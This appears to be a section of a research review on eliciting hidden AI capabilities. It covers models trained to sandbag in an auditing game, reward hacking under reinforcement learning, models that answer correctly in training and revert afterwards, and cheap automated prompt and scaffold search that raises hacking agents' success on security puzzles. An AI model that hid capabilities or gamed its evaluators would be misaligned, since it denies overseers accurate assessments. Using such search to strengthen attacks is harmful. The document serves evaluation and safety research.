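The three ordinary models also had oddities. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. Yew was a copy of Llama 8B with extra layers that did nothing, which made it look like a larger model. The blue team could compare each model with the original Llama 8B, which it knew to be ordinary.

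In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It put the probability of sandbagging between 91% and 95% for the three ordinary models and at 25% for Cedar, which was sandbagging, and reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The rules for winning probably pushed the team towards extreme probabilities, but they don't explain why it ranked the models in nearly the reverse of the correct order.

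Most of these judgements relied on prompting. The team tried worked examples and sixteen alternative system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's question). They expected the right prompt to improve a sandbagging model's performance much more than an ordinary one's. Some prompts, such as Bible verses, would not obviously help an honest model.

Contrary to expectation, ordinary models often gained as much as the sandbagging ones, sometimes from prompts unrelated to the task. Cedar typically gained less than Yew or the original Llama 8B. Comparison with Llama 8B didn't help, because different ordinary models responded to different prompts. A gain from prompting shows that the previous prompt was not the best one, which is true of nearly every model, but it is little evidence of why.

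Chance made the comparison harder still. The five models, their tests and the sixteen prompts made more than 300 combinations, too many for the team to repeat each one often enough to be confident in the result. Suppose a model has a 28% chance of solving each of 78 security puzzles, whatever the prompt. The standard error of its score on one run would be about 5 points, and the best of sixteen prompts would beat the true rate by about 9 points through luck alone. The error would be smaller if the puzzles differed in difficulty. The team's suspicion of Oak on these puzzles proved correct, but it was based on a gain of only 8 points.

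Reading transcripts did not settle which models were hiding capabilities. Cedar's wrong answers looked like a small model's honest mistakes because the red team had trained it on such mistakes. Yew's looked suspicious because the blue team expected more from a model of its apparent size. Maple scored 5% at noughts and crosses, where Llama 8B scored 97%, but the unaltered version of Maple had scored 4%. Simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity flagged Cedar on many tests, but the blue team gave them little weight, partly because they also flagged Baobab's double negatives.

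The blue team had done better in an easier trial game. One of the sandbagging models in that game had learned from deliberately wrong answers, and its programs contained odd mistakes, such as rounding to one decimal place when the task asked for two. The blue team gave it a 91% probability of sandbagging. After the game, researchers found that telling this model to be helpful, harmless and honest reliably recovered its programming skill. How well prompts and transcripts work therefore depends heavily on the method used to hide the capability, which testers cannot know in advance.

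### What one demonstration did

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to sixteen demonstrations per test, but it mostly used one. For each test, the team chose a problem that the model had struggled with and a transcript of Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, solving it. It then trained the model on that transcript repeatedly and kept the highest-scoring version. The team expected a single example to unlock a hidden capability without teaching an ordinary model very much.

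The first half of that expectation held. Cedar gained the most on the tests where it had hidden the most capability, and training always raised its score above its password score. The blue team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%.

The team then made a new mistake with Oak. It hadn't had time to set up training on tasks that use tools, so it trained Oak on reasoning and programming examples and checked whether Oak's score on the security puzzles improved. It didn't, and the team lowered its probability from 93% to 49%. Analysis after the game showed that one demonstration of a security puzzle would have raised the score by 35 points.

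This result on transfer between tasks is much less encouraging than the one in 2024. A single science demonstration raised Cedar's score by 17 points on the security puzzles and 41 at noughts and crosses, but Oak showed almost no transfer. Testers who train a model on harmless tasks, hoping to release a hidden dangerous skill, could see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the skill is absent.

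Oak also shows why the password score is not a maximum. It scored 28% on the security puzzles when locked and 41% with the password, while the original Llama 70B had scored 56%. The red team's training had evidently damaged the skill as well as hiding it. A gain of 35 points over the locked score would take Oak to about 63%, a recovery rate of roughly 270%. Some of that gain is probably repair and new learning, so it overstates how much skill was hidden.

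Training on one demonstration also improved ordinary models. Baobab gained 10 points on science questions, and the original Llama 8B gained 10 points on some of the reasoning tasks, whether the demonstration was a reasoning problem or a programming one. Keeping the best-scoring version from each training run must have inflated these gains somewhat, just as choosing the best of many prompts does. The blue team classified two of the five models correctly and ran out of time before it could train Yew.

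The cause of a gain matters less for a release decision than it did in the game. A developer needs to know if a little training makes a model dangerous, whether or not the model was sandbagging. The study therefore recommends that developers focus on removing underperformance by training on the test task, and treats detection as a separate and harder problem.

That advice can also lead testers to overestimate a model. At noughts and crosses, most models, sandbagging or not, reached nearly 100% after one demonstration. Their opponent always responded in the same way, so they could win every game by repeating the moves they had seen. Testers who took that score as the model's ability would be mistaking memory of a single game for skill. On a danger test, the same error could block the release of a model that has learned one answer but cannot do the task in general. The final measurement therefore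 needs problems whose answers the demonstrations don't reveal.

Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests cut refusals almost to zero, but it did not recover their hidden performance, and scores on most tests went down. Earlier experiments, including *The Elicitation Game*, had recovered hidden performance this way, perhaps because their training examples were closer to the tests. Clymer expected similar training to fix broad underperformance, but it did not fix Cedar's. A helpful-only model may therefore still perform below its ability even if it no longer refuses requests.

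After the game, the researchers also added random noise to the models' weights, since noise might disrupt the sandbagging before it disrupted the hidden skill. On tasks where a model was sandbagging, the best noisy version scored about 9% above the original on average, compared with about 4% on tasks where it was performing well. For models trained to sandbag, this difference was too small and erratic to be much use. The same technique had roughly doubled scores in models that had only been told to underperform.

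### Recovering skills that testers cannot demonstrate

AISI's blue team had demonstrations from a model better than the ones it was testing. Testers of the most capable models may have no better model to provide demonstrations, and on hard problems even experts may be unable to check the answers. Ryd and colleagues, who included researchers from the MATS training programme, Redwood Research, Oxford and Anthropic, studied this situation in 2026. The Decoder reported their results in *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally*.

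The red team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers in up to 90% of cases when instructed to. The blue team tried to restore the model's performance on olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming problems. It had only ten examples with verified answers and a weaker model, either GPT-4o-mini or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, to supply demonstrations and judge answers. The red team knew how the blue team would train the model and could prepare for it, so the results should tend to understate how well this training works.

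| Training | Share of true performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Supervised, on GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85–94% |
| Supervised, on Llama 8B's answers (mathematics) | 40% |
| Supervised, on ten verified examples | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | almost always failed |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 88–99%, even with Llama 8B as supervisor |

When the blue team used reinforcement learning alone, the model usually learned to write wrong answers that the weaker judge accepted. Its reward rose but its accuracy did not, which is reward hacking. In mathematics, almost no run produced a real gain. Testers of an ordinary model would have seen only the rising reward and might have mistaken it for successful elicitation. Rewarding the model on the ten verified problems avoided the weaker judge but also failed, because the model produced too few correct answers for the training to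 reinforce.

Supervised training before reinforcement learning changed the outcome. Even poor demonstrations broke the model's habit of giving wrong answers, so it began to produce some correct ones that reinforcement learning could build on. Greenblatt and colleagues had found something similar when they started reinforcement learning from a model trained on middling answers. In several tasks, however, reinforcement learning alone had unlocked their models, and later locked models have been more resistant. Jang and colleagues found in 2026 that models can be made to resist elicitation through reinforcement learning, although supervised fine-tuning on ordinary examples quickly recovered the hidden capabilities.

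The result with ten verified examples is perhaps the most useful one for danger tests, because a developer may not be able to pay experts for thousands of model answers in a hazardous field but can pay for ten. On these tasks, the ten examples recovered almost as much as the combined method did with a very weak supervisor. The range still matters, since a method that recovers 83% can leave a model just below a capability threshold it would otherwise cross.

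The combined method worked much less well when the sandbagging model could tell training from deployment. With Llama 8B as supervisor, recovery fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science questions. In some runs, reinforcement learning undid part of the gains from supervised training, because the model answered correctly during training and went back to sandbagging afterwards.

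This failure is a bigger problem for getting useful work from a model than for testing it for danger. A model that answers correctly during training has shown that it can, so testers can record its score even if it later reverts. They would need to measure performance under training conditions, on new problems and with a scorer they trust. If their only scorer is a weak model, high training scores could again be the result of reward hacking.

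### Planted locks and natural shortfalls

Across these studies, good demonstrations of the test task recovered more of the hidden capabilities, and more reliably, than prompts or rewards alone. The studies provide the best available ranking of elicitation methods because researchers knew which capabilities were hidden. How well the recovery rates apply to ordinary models depends on how closely the method of hiding a capability resembles whatever causes those models to underperform.

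Some evidence suggests that planted locks are unusually fragile. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models on a few of the weak model's bad answers, scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Bad answers can't have taught the models to do better, so the training must have accidentally weakened the lock. An ordinary model that underperforms has no such lock. Locked models had also recently been trained on the hidden skill, which may have made it easier to recover than an ability an ordinary model rarely uses.

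To test whether a more deeply embedded lock is harder to remove, Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions to short strings of digits. Some models learned the skill before the lock was added, and others had the lock from the start. The second group needed two to four times as much data to unlock. All the models eventually unlocked with fairly few demonstrations, but results from 18-million-weight models on a toy task may not carry over to a large model whose shortfall developed during its main training.

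A capability hidden on purpose can also be harder to elicit than one a model fails to show by accident. AISI's red team designed Cedar's and Oak's training to defeat the blue team, whereas a model that fails because of a confusing prompt or a badly described tool may need only a better prompt. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might have to reason about it first, and testers could catch it by reading that reasoning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* suggests that this kind of sandbagging may be easier to detect than a built-in reflex, but also that the model might adapt to resist elicitation, which a reflex cannot do.

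Password-locked models hide capabilities that the right prompt would bring out, so experiments on them cannot show how much a new scaffold, better tools or extensive further training would add. The studies mostly tested large models on tasks with clear right answers. Ryd and colleagues used short, single-step problems, which give a model far fewer chances to underperform subtly than a research project lasting several days. None of the studies tests the theoretical reasons why fine-tuning might fail on such long tasks.

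The samples are small as well. In AISI's final game, training on one demonstration worked on both sandbagging models. With two successes in two attempts, the lower bound on the method's success rate is only 22% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a failed attempt to elicit a dangerous skill would reduce the odds that the model has it by only about a fifth, even if the method never gave false alarms. Developers could estimate the rate more precisely by hiding capabilities in copies of their own models in many different ways and running their usual elicitation on each copy, though the result would apply only to models that hide their abilities in a similar way.

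## Experiments that search over prompts and scaffolds

An ordinary model has no password-unlocked score as a target, but researchers can use a program to search for better prompts and scaffolds and measure how much the score rises. The increase depends on how poor the original prompt and scaffold were, and some of it may come from fixing problems with the test rather than eliciting more skill.

### Rewriting prompts after reading the failures

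In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a program that searches for better prompts by having a language model read failed attempts and then rewrite the prompt. The model reads the attempts because a score of zero doesn't show whether the model being tested misunderstood the task, made a mistake partway through or forgot to state its answer. GEPA can handle systems with several prompts, such as one for finding documents and another for writing the answer, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

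The researchers divide the development set into tasks for learning and tasks for comparing candidates. The search starts from a pool that holds only the original prompts, then repeats five steps:

1. Pick a candidate from the pool.
2. Run it on a few learning tasks, and keep the transcripts along with any text the scorer produces, such as error messages.
3. Show all of this to a language model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites one prompt.
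4. Run the new version on the same few tasks, and discard it unless the score improves.
5. If the score does improve, run the new version on all the comparison tasks and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the comparison tasks.

In the first step, GEPA finds the candidates that score highest on each comparison task, then picks one of them at random, favouring those that lead on more tasks. Suppose one prompt solves 60 of 100 tasks and another solves only 30, including five that the first does not. GEPA may still build on the weaker prompt and whatever idea solved those five tasks, whereas a program that always built on the top scorer would abandon both.

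Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always building on the best candidate and 5.1 for keeping a short list of the best. This is direct evidence that a search can get stuck if it keeps only immediate improvements, whereas AlphaCode's uneven progress was only weak evidence of this.

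Across six benchmarks, including mathematics, fact-checking and following instructions, GEPA raised a model's average score on held-out tasks from 45.2 to 54.9. Reinforcement learning on the same model reached 48.9 after 24,000 attempts per benchmark, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average. Reinforcement learning scored higher on competition mathematics, at 38% compared with GEPA's 32%.

The prompts that GEPA found using Qwen3 8B also worked unchanged on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, raising its average score by 9.0 points. If this holds for hazardous tasks, someone could run the search cheaply on a small model at home, then use the resulting prompt on a company's stronger model. The company would never see the thousands of failed attempts that might have alerted it.

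An attacker may also care about only one task. Agrawal and colleagues tested a harmless equivalent by running GEPA directly on the tasks they wanted solved, which involved writing fast code for a specialised chip. GPT-4o, correcting its own work up to ten times, produced code that used 4% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average. With GEPA, the average was 31%, although Agrawal and colleagues call these results early. A score obtained this way shows what someone with a fixed goal and a reliable scorer could achieve, but it does not predict performance on new tasks.

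### Letting a model design the scaffold

GEPA changes the instructions but keeps the working procedure around the model fixed. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had a model write that procedure too. They called the research area ADAS and their algorithm Meta Agent Search.

Since a scaffold is software, a model that can program can invent new ones. The search program keeps an archive of scaffolds and their scores, which usually starts with a few known designs, such as one in which several copies of a model debate the answer. A model called the meta agent reads the archive, describes a new design, writes the code and reviews it twice to check that the idea is new. The search program then runs the scaffold on development tasks. If the code crashes, the meta agent can try to repair it up to five times. The new scaffold enters the archive with its score, however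 low, and the next round begins. According to *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025), two other systems, AutoFlow and Weak-for-Strong, follow the same cycle of sampling, evaluating and repeating.

Weak designs stay in the archive because a later design may use part of them. On a set of visual logic puzzles, the best scaffold after 25 rounds combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12, none of which had scored well at first.

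GPT-4 designed the scaffolds, and the weaker GPT-3.5 worked inside them. On mathematics problems, the best discovered scaffold solved 53% of held-out tasks, against 39% for the best of seven hand-designed scaffolds and 31% for a search over prompts alone. On graduate-level science questions, the best discovered scaffold scored 35%, against 32% for the best hand-designed one, a difference within the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge to answer the science questions, which no scaffold could supply, but knew enough mathematics and mostly made careless mistakes that a good scaffold could catch.

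That explanation implies that, in tests for dangerous capabilities, scaffold search helps most when a model has the necessary knowledge but uses it unreliably. The evidence for the explanation is limited to single-step questions and one very old model. Current models do much of their checking and revising before they answer, so a scaffold that adds those steps may help them less.

### Eight GPU hours against security puzzles

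In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues from Princeton University, Microsoft and the University of California, Irvine, applied both ideas to hacking. They asked how much an attacker with a small computing budget could improve an agent using only a scorer that recognises success, without expert advice or a stronger model to learn from.

The target model was Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open model built for programming. Wei and colleagues tested it on InterCode CTF, a collection of 100 security puzzles for high-school students, in which the solver has to find a hidden string of text called a flag. They removed 10 puzzles that nobody could solve as supplied and divided the rest into two sets of similar difficulty, with 54 tasks for development and 36 for testing. The model solved 58% of the test tasks with one attempt per task and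 at most 20 rounds of interaction.

The attacker could vary five things:

- the number of attempts at each task
- the number of rounds allowed in each attempt
- the prompt for a task, which the model rewrites after failing
- the model's weights, by training on its own successful attempts
- the scaffold's workflow, using a search adapted from ADAS

With 8 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, at a cost of less than $36, the attacker could improve performance by "more than 40%". This figure is relative. The model's baseline was about 58%, and the study's counts of failed tasks put it at about 81% after ten attempts with rewritten prompts, a gain of about 23 percentage points.

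Those counts also give some idea of where the gain came from. They are averages over repeated runs on the 36 test tasks.

| | Unsolved tasks | Output the scaffold couldn't read | Ran out of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 16.2 | 2.9 | 7.3 |
| Ten attempts, prompt rewritten after each failure | 6.7 | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| Ten attempts, same prompt | 7.0 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| One attempt, best workflow in the counts | 13.2 | 0 | 9.4 |

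The model rewrites a prompt by reading the transcript of its last failure and its earlier advice to itself, then writing a short note on what to stop doing and what to try. The program adds the note to the task description and starts again from a clean copy of the puzzle. Wei and colleagues conclude that this works better than simple repetition because the model searches more efficiently. A model restarted with the same prompt can make the same mistake ten times because it has no record of its earlier attempts.

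The explanation is plausible, but the counts give it little support. Ten attempts with the same prompt left only 0.3 more tasks unsolved than rewriting the prompt between attempts, so nearly all of the 40% gain came from having ten attempts instead of one. Both methods also eliminated almost all failures caused by unreadable output. Between two and ten attempts, rewriting never led by as much as one task. The two methods were run separately, and their counts differed by 1.1 tasks after the first attempt, before any prompt had changed, so rewriting's lead was smaller than a difference that arose by chance.

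Comparing the methods with equal compute gives better evidence for rewriting. Eight GPU hours allow up to 33 plain attempts at each task but at most 15 with rewriting, because the model also has to read the failure and write the note. Wei and colleagues still ranked rewriting first at that budget. Testers who only repeat the same prompt will probably understate what an attacker could do, though only slightly on these puzzles.

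Searching for a better workflow, with the same Qwen model as the meta agent, achieved less. The number of unsolved tasks fell from 16.2 to 13.2 after two rounds of search and was 13.4 after nine. Failures from unreadable output fell by 2.9, nearly the size of the whole gain. The search therefore seems mainly to have found a scaffold that could parse the model's output, although the counts do not track individual tasks and more attempts ran out of rounds.

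Wei and colleagues blame the uneven progress of the workflow search on its weak feedback. The meta agent received only the share of the 54 development tasks that each workflow solved. If a workflow had a 58% chance of solving each task, its score in a single run would have a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points, or between three and four tasks. A new workflow that solved two more tasks on average could easily score worse than the old one, which would mislead the meta agent. The error is smaller if the puzzles vary in difficulty, and repeating the runs also reduces it but takes more computing time. Hu and colleagues had already suggested giving the meta agent detailed logs as well as scores, which is close to what GEPA does for prompts.

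The results of training the model on its own successes are harder to interpret. Wei and colleagues report that 33 successful transcripts were enough to improve results on the test tasks, but in their failure counts the number of unsolved tasks rose slightly, from 16.2 to 16.8.

### When a failed attempt cannot be undone

Ten attempts help an attacker only if they can start over each time, for instance on a private copy of a program. Wei and colleagues call an environment stateful if earlier actions change what happens next, as when a login page locks the account after a few wrong guesses. In stateful environments, they measured performance by the success rate on the first attempt.

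This rule excludes repeated attempts and rewriting prompts after failure, the two methods of improving the agent that required the least compute. The attacker can still give the agent more rounds within its one attempt, but this stopped helping at 40 rounds. The remaining methods require preparation on practice tasks. Testing each new workflow takes about two GPU hours and the final measurement another 1.3, so the budget of eight covers only three iterations of workflow search. Fine-tuning and its tests take 7.1 GPU hours. The attacker could therefore make large gains within this budget only where it could start again.

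Being able to restart would be less of an advantage for a better-funded attacker. The attacker has to prepare only once and can then use the improved agent against many targets. Eight GPU hours is also a tiny budget for a criminal group. Wei and colleagues chose it to show how much even a little computing can add.

The study probably overstates first-attempt success in real settings where mistakes have consequences. Its agents worked on practice puzzles and could submit repeated wrong flags within a single attempt, while a real system might have raised an alarm after the first mistake. When testing for dangerous capabilities, developers need to report performance both with and without restarts, and say which threat each result represents.

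### What people achieved by hand on the same puzzles

InterCode CTF has an unusually long record of people improving scaffolds by hand. In the original 2023 study, GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 puzzles. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81. Later that year, EnIGMA, an agent with specially built interactive tools, solved 72 of 100. In December 2024, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues reported in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* that, after they had worked on it for several weeks, their agent solved 81 of 85, or 95%. It used GPT-4o to act and the stronger o1-preview to plan, and had up to five attempts at each puzzle.

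The jump from DeepMind's 30% to 95% reflects better elicitation, but also different models and slightly different sets of puzzles. Turtayev and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with different scaffolds, which allows a fairer comparison. With a scaffold based on the original one, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 puzzles in one attempt and 43 when given ten attempts. With the final scaffold, and GPT-4o also doing the planning, it solved 79 when given five attempts.

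Most of the changes were simple. The agent could see its full history, had more rounds to work with, had common tools already installed, and had to reason before each action. Forcing its output into a fixed structure made more difference than most of the changes, because it helped the agent write valid commands and submit flags in the right form. The final agent solved eight fewer puzzles without the fixed structure, compared with three fewer without the planning step and three fewer without the extra software.

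Memorisation may explain part of the 95% score. The puzzles had been public for years, and an earlier agent built on GPT-3.5 sometimes submitted flags from other puzzles. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, though they thought seven of these might have been easy to guess. Even if all nine were memorised, they would explain at most a quarter of the 36 extra puzzles, but the model may also have seen written solutions during training. The team also developed its scaffolds on the same 85 puzzles used for the final score, so the result does not show how well the agent would do on new ones.

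People reached 95% and Wei and colleagues' search reached 81%, but this difference doesn't show that people are better than automated search. GPT-4o is a stronger model than the Qwen model in the Princeton study, and the test tasks and number of attempts also differed. Neither study gave human experts and a search program the same model and budget, and a testing team would need that comparison before replacing one with the other.

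### Better answers or better formatting

Reducing unreadable output accounted for much of the improvement on the security puzzles. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, studied this more closely in mathematics. They used GEPA to improve the prompt for DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model, with Claude Opus 4.8 rewriting the instructions. On 250 held-out problems, the new prompt raised the score from 85.2% to 90.8%. It corrected 18 wrong answers but introduced 4 new errors.

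They then examined each answer that had changed. In 12 of the 18 improvements, the model had previously used up its token budget without giving an answer that the scorer could find. In the other 6, it had already given a correct answer in a form that the scorer rejected, such as 106 instead of 106°. They found no case where the new prompt had demonstrably corrected faulty mathematics. The first 12 cases had no visible working to check, so better reasoning may have helped there, but the new prompt mostly told the model to give only the final answer in the required format.

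The same procedure raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 82.8% to 90.4%, with 22 answers gained and 3 lost. Giummarra and colleagues did not publish a similar examination of those answers, so more of this gain may reflect real problem-solving. On questions that require combining facts from several passages, GEPA improved neither model, and for Qwen it returned the original one-line prompt. A second optimiser, SkillOpt, edits a page of written advice that the model reads before each task. On the same type of question, it raised Qwen's score from 62.0 to 77.6 on the tasks that guided the search but lowered it by 3.2 points on held-out tasks. This is an extreme example of how selecting the highest-scoring candidate on a small development set can mislead.

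Formatting can also hide a capability almost completely. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for instructions that made GPT-5 Mini perform worse without contradicting the task. A prompt padded with irrelevant trivia cut the model's score on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%. In most replies, the model copied the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of filling in its answer.

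How much a formatting gain matters for a danger test depends on who or what uses the output. A person reading the number 106 does not need the degree sign, so a test that marks it wrong understates the help the person would get. An agent's commands have to run on a computer, and a badly formed command fails. But an attacker could probably correct the formatting in an afternoon, as Turtayev and colleagues' fixed output structure suggests. In both cases the developer should base its decision on the score after formatting errors are corrected.

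Knowing the source of a gain helps testers predict what more searching would find. Gains from better formatting stop once the scorer can read every answer. If a new scaffold lets the model complete tasks it previously got wrong, a better scaffold might extend the gain. Before crediting the search with finding new skill, testers can check how much of the gain comes from formatting by adding only the formatting rules to the original prompt, or by rescoring the old answers with a more tolerant scorer.

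### From practice puzzles to dangerous tasks

Automated search needs a scorer that is fast, cheap and hard to game. Wei and colleagues argue that cybersecurity is unusually suitable because the agent either finds the flag or does not, so success is obvious. Attackers can also easily tell whether they have succeeded, and they have a financial reason to keep searching. A plan for work in a biology laboratory cannot be checked as quickly. Testers would have to pay experts to grade thousands of answers or use a language model as the scorer, which invites reward hacking. None of the studies described here searched over scaffolds for tests of dangerous biological or chemical capabilities, so they provide little evidence of how much such a search would add in those areas.

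Difficulty also limits the search. On Cybench, a collection of 40 harder security puzzles, Wei and colleagues' model solved an average of 2.6 in one attempt, and on another 200 from university competitions it averaged 6.5. Raising the limit from 20 to 30 rounds changed these figures by less than half a task. A search has little to learn from when almost every attempt fails, and Wei and colleagues tried prompt rewriting and workflow search only on the easier puzzles. The easier puzzles are still used for small models, as in *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026), but Turtayev and colleagues already considered them too easy for the leading models of 2024.

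The gain from a search depends on how good the starting point is, so it is hard to predict one model's gain from another's. In *Evolving Excellence*, Brookes, Voskanyan and colleagues (2025) tested Artemis, a commercial product that searches over prompts, tool descriptions and settings together. They report a 37% improvement in accuracy for a small model on primary-school mathematics, but only 10% to 14% for two programming agents, and conclude that a well-tuned agent may have little left to gain. Their caution is more credible because most of them work for the company that sells Artemis and so have a reason to favour large gains. Similarly, in a pilot study by Giummarra and colleagues, neither optimiser could improve on a prompt that a person had already tuned.

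When a search finds no improvement, the starting scaffold may already be good or the search may be too weak, so testers need a positive control here too. For example, they could start the search from the scaffold with which GPT-4o solved 43 of 85 puzzles in ten attempts, and check whether the search reaches about 79. If it stalled at 50, its results would be poor evidence that a new model had reached its limit.

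## Experiments that vary the computing budget

Testers can often raise a model's score by letting it work for longer, without changing its prompt, tools or weights. A model that fails a task after processing two million tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write) may solve it after twenty million. AISI has published several experiments on this effect, and the results suggest that many tests of cyberattack skill stop too soon.

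### How a bigger budget becomes a search

An agent typically rereads its history at each step, and this reading counts towards its token budget. An agent that takes 100 steps with a history of 100,000 tokens uses about 10 million tokens, even if it writes only a few pages.

Testers can spend a larger budget in series, on one long attempt, or in parallel, on several separate ones. In a long attempt, the agent can learn from approaches that fail, but an early mistake may mislead it for the rest of the run. Separate attempts raise pass@k whenever the model has some chance of success, but each starts afresh and can't use what the others discovered.

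Testers can also let the agent submit an answer, keep working and submit again. If the scorer reports whether each answer was right, the agent can use the results to choose its next answer, which turns a long attempt into a small automated search. Attackers often have such feedback when hacking, but may lack it when asking a hard science question.

### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., June 2026) reports AISI's broadest experiment of this kind. It covered 12 models and seven benchmarks, though no benchmark included all 12. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, attempted five benchmarks in programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. For cybersecurity, the researchers reused earlier AISI results from ten models on 71 security puzzles and from five models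 on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones.

The five main benchmarks used the same simple scaffold. Whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older parts with a summary so it could keep working past the limit on how much text it can read at once. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but a second language model ended the attempt if three answers in a row meant the same thing.

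Each model attempted every task five times under each of two conditions. In the first, the scaffold confirmed only that it had saved each answer. In the second, it reported whether each answer was correct (or, on the medical benchmark, gave a partial mark) and ended the attempt at the first fully correct answer. The table compares scores at each benchmark's usual budget with scores at the study's limit, averaged over the six models and both conditions.

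| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
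| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains in programming depend on the starting point, because McFadyen and colleagues measured them from the top of the usual range. AISI's July follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. The figures are compatible if most of the improvement comes before the budget reaches the top of the usual range. The FrontierMath result is less certain because the study used only 12 of its problems. Each is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is fewer than one and a half problems per model.

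On HealthBench, the scores of all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and a medical conversation offers little to check. However, when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten separate attempts, the chance that at least one reached the pass mark was 78%, compared with 50% for a single long attempt. The pass mark was the median score, so a slight improvement near it counted as a full success. Even so, the result shows that more attempts can help after making each attempt longer has stopped helping.

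Splitting the budget among several attempts also helped on Humanity's Last Exam, where success rose from 42% to 61%. On the programming and mathematics benchmarks, it added only 3 to 6 points, and only near the largest budgets, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one.

Feedback on correctness mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Resubmission added 25 points there when the scaffold told the model whether it was right, and 9 points without this feedback. The models kept improving for 12 or 13 submissions, so some of the gain may have come from ruling out wrong guesses. A person without an answer key could not give this feedback, so McFadyen and colleagues consider it most realistic for tasks that a program can check, and less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning.

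Even without feedback, the scoring was generous, because an attempt counted as successful if any submission was right, including one that the model later replaced with a wrong answer. Scoring only the first or the last submission lowered success rates on most benchmarks. The published curves therefore apply to a user who can recognise a correct answer when the model produces one.

### Security puzzles that need tens of millions of tokens

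AISI's evidence on cybersecurity began with an experiment it ran with the security company Irregular and published in March 2026 as *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. The experiment found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The July follow-up gives the same share for tasks that needed at least 10 million tokens. Testers with a smaller budget would have concluded that the models could not do these tasks.

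These long attempts, with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 each on average and always less than $60, which would not deter a criminal. Testers pay more because they need many attempts. Running ten models five times on each of 71 puzzles with a single scaffold would cost about $35,000 at the average price.

In the March experiment, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points each. At that rate, if a developer had set a capability threshold at 25%, the model would cross it at about 26 million tokens. In a test capped at 10 million, it would score about 17%, apparently well short of the threshold.

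AISI also expresses the effect as a time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. On security puzzles, the 80% time horizon at the frontier rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours over the same range.

The budget also changes how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. On a logarithmic scale, a trend that much steeper would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently. The newer models also used fewer tokens, but only on some benchmarks.

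The jump from 2 to 14 hours warrants caution for two reasons. First, the estimate at 50 million tokens probably depends on very few failures. In a July note on ways to measure agents, METR (2026) quotes AISI as saying that success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap were too high to calculate a time horizon. Second, AISI later obtained a time horizon with a statistical method that keeps such estimates from becoming extreme, so the result may depend heavily on that method's assumptions.

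Testers may also overestimate the gain from extra tokens if they take the low-budget scores from the early part of long attempts. An agent told it has 50 million tokens may spend longer exploring, whereas one told it has only 2.5 million might immediately try the most likely solution. METR recommends telling agents their budget and how their work will be scored, but says it is unclear how much difference this makes in practice.

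### Human time as a guide to the budget

AISI found that tasks which take people longer also require more tokens. It compared the two for 78 of its security puzzles and 211 of METR's software tasks, using the cheapest successful attempt by any agent on each task. The results roughly follow a power law:

tokens needed = a × (human hours)^b

The fitted exponent b was between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if b is 1, and about 62% more if b is 0.7.

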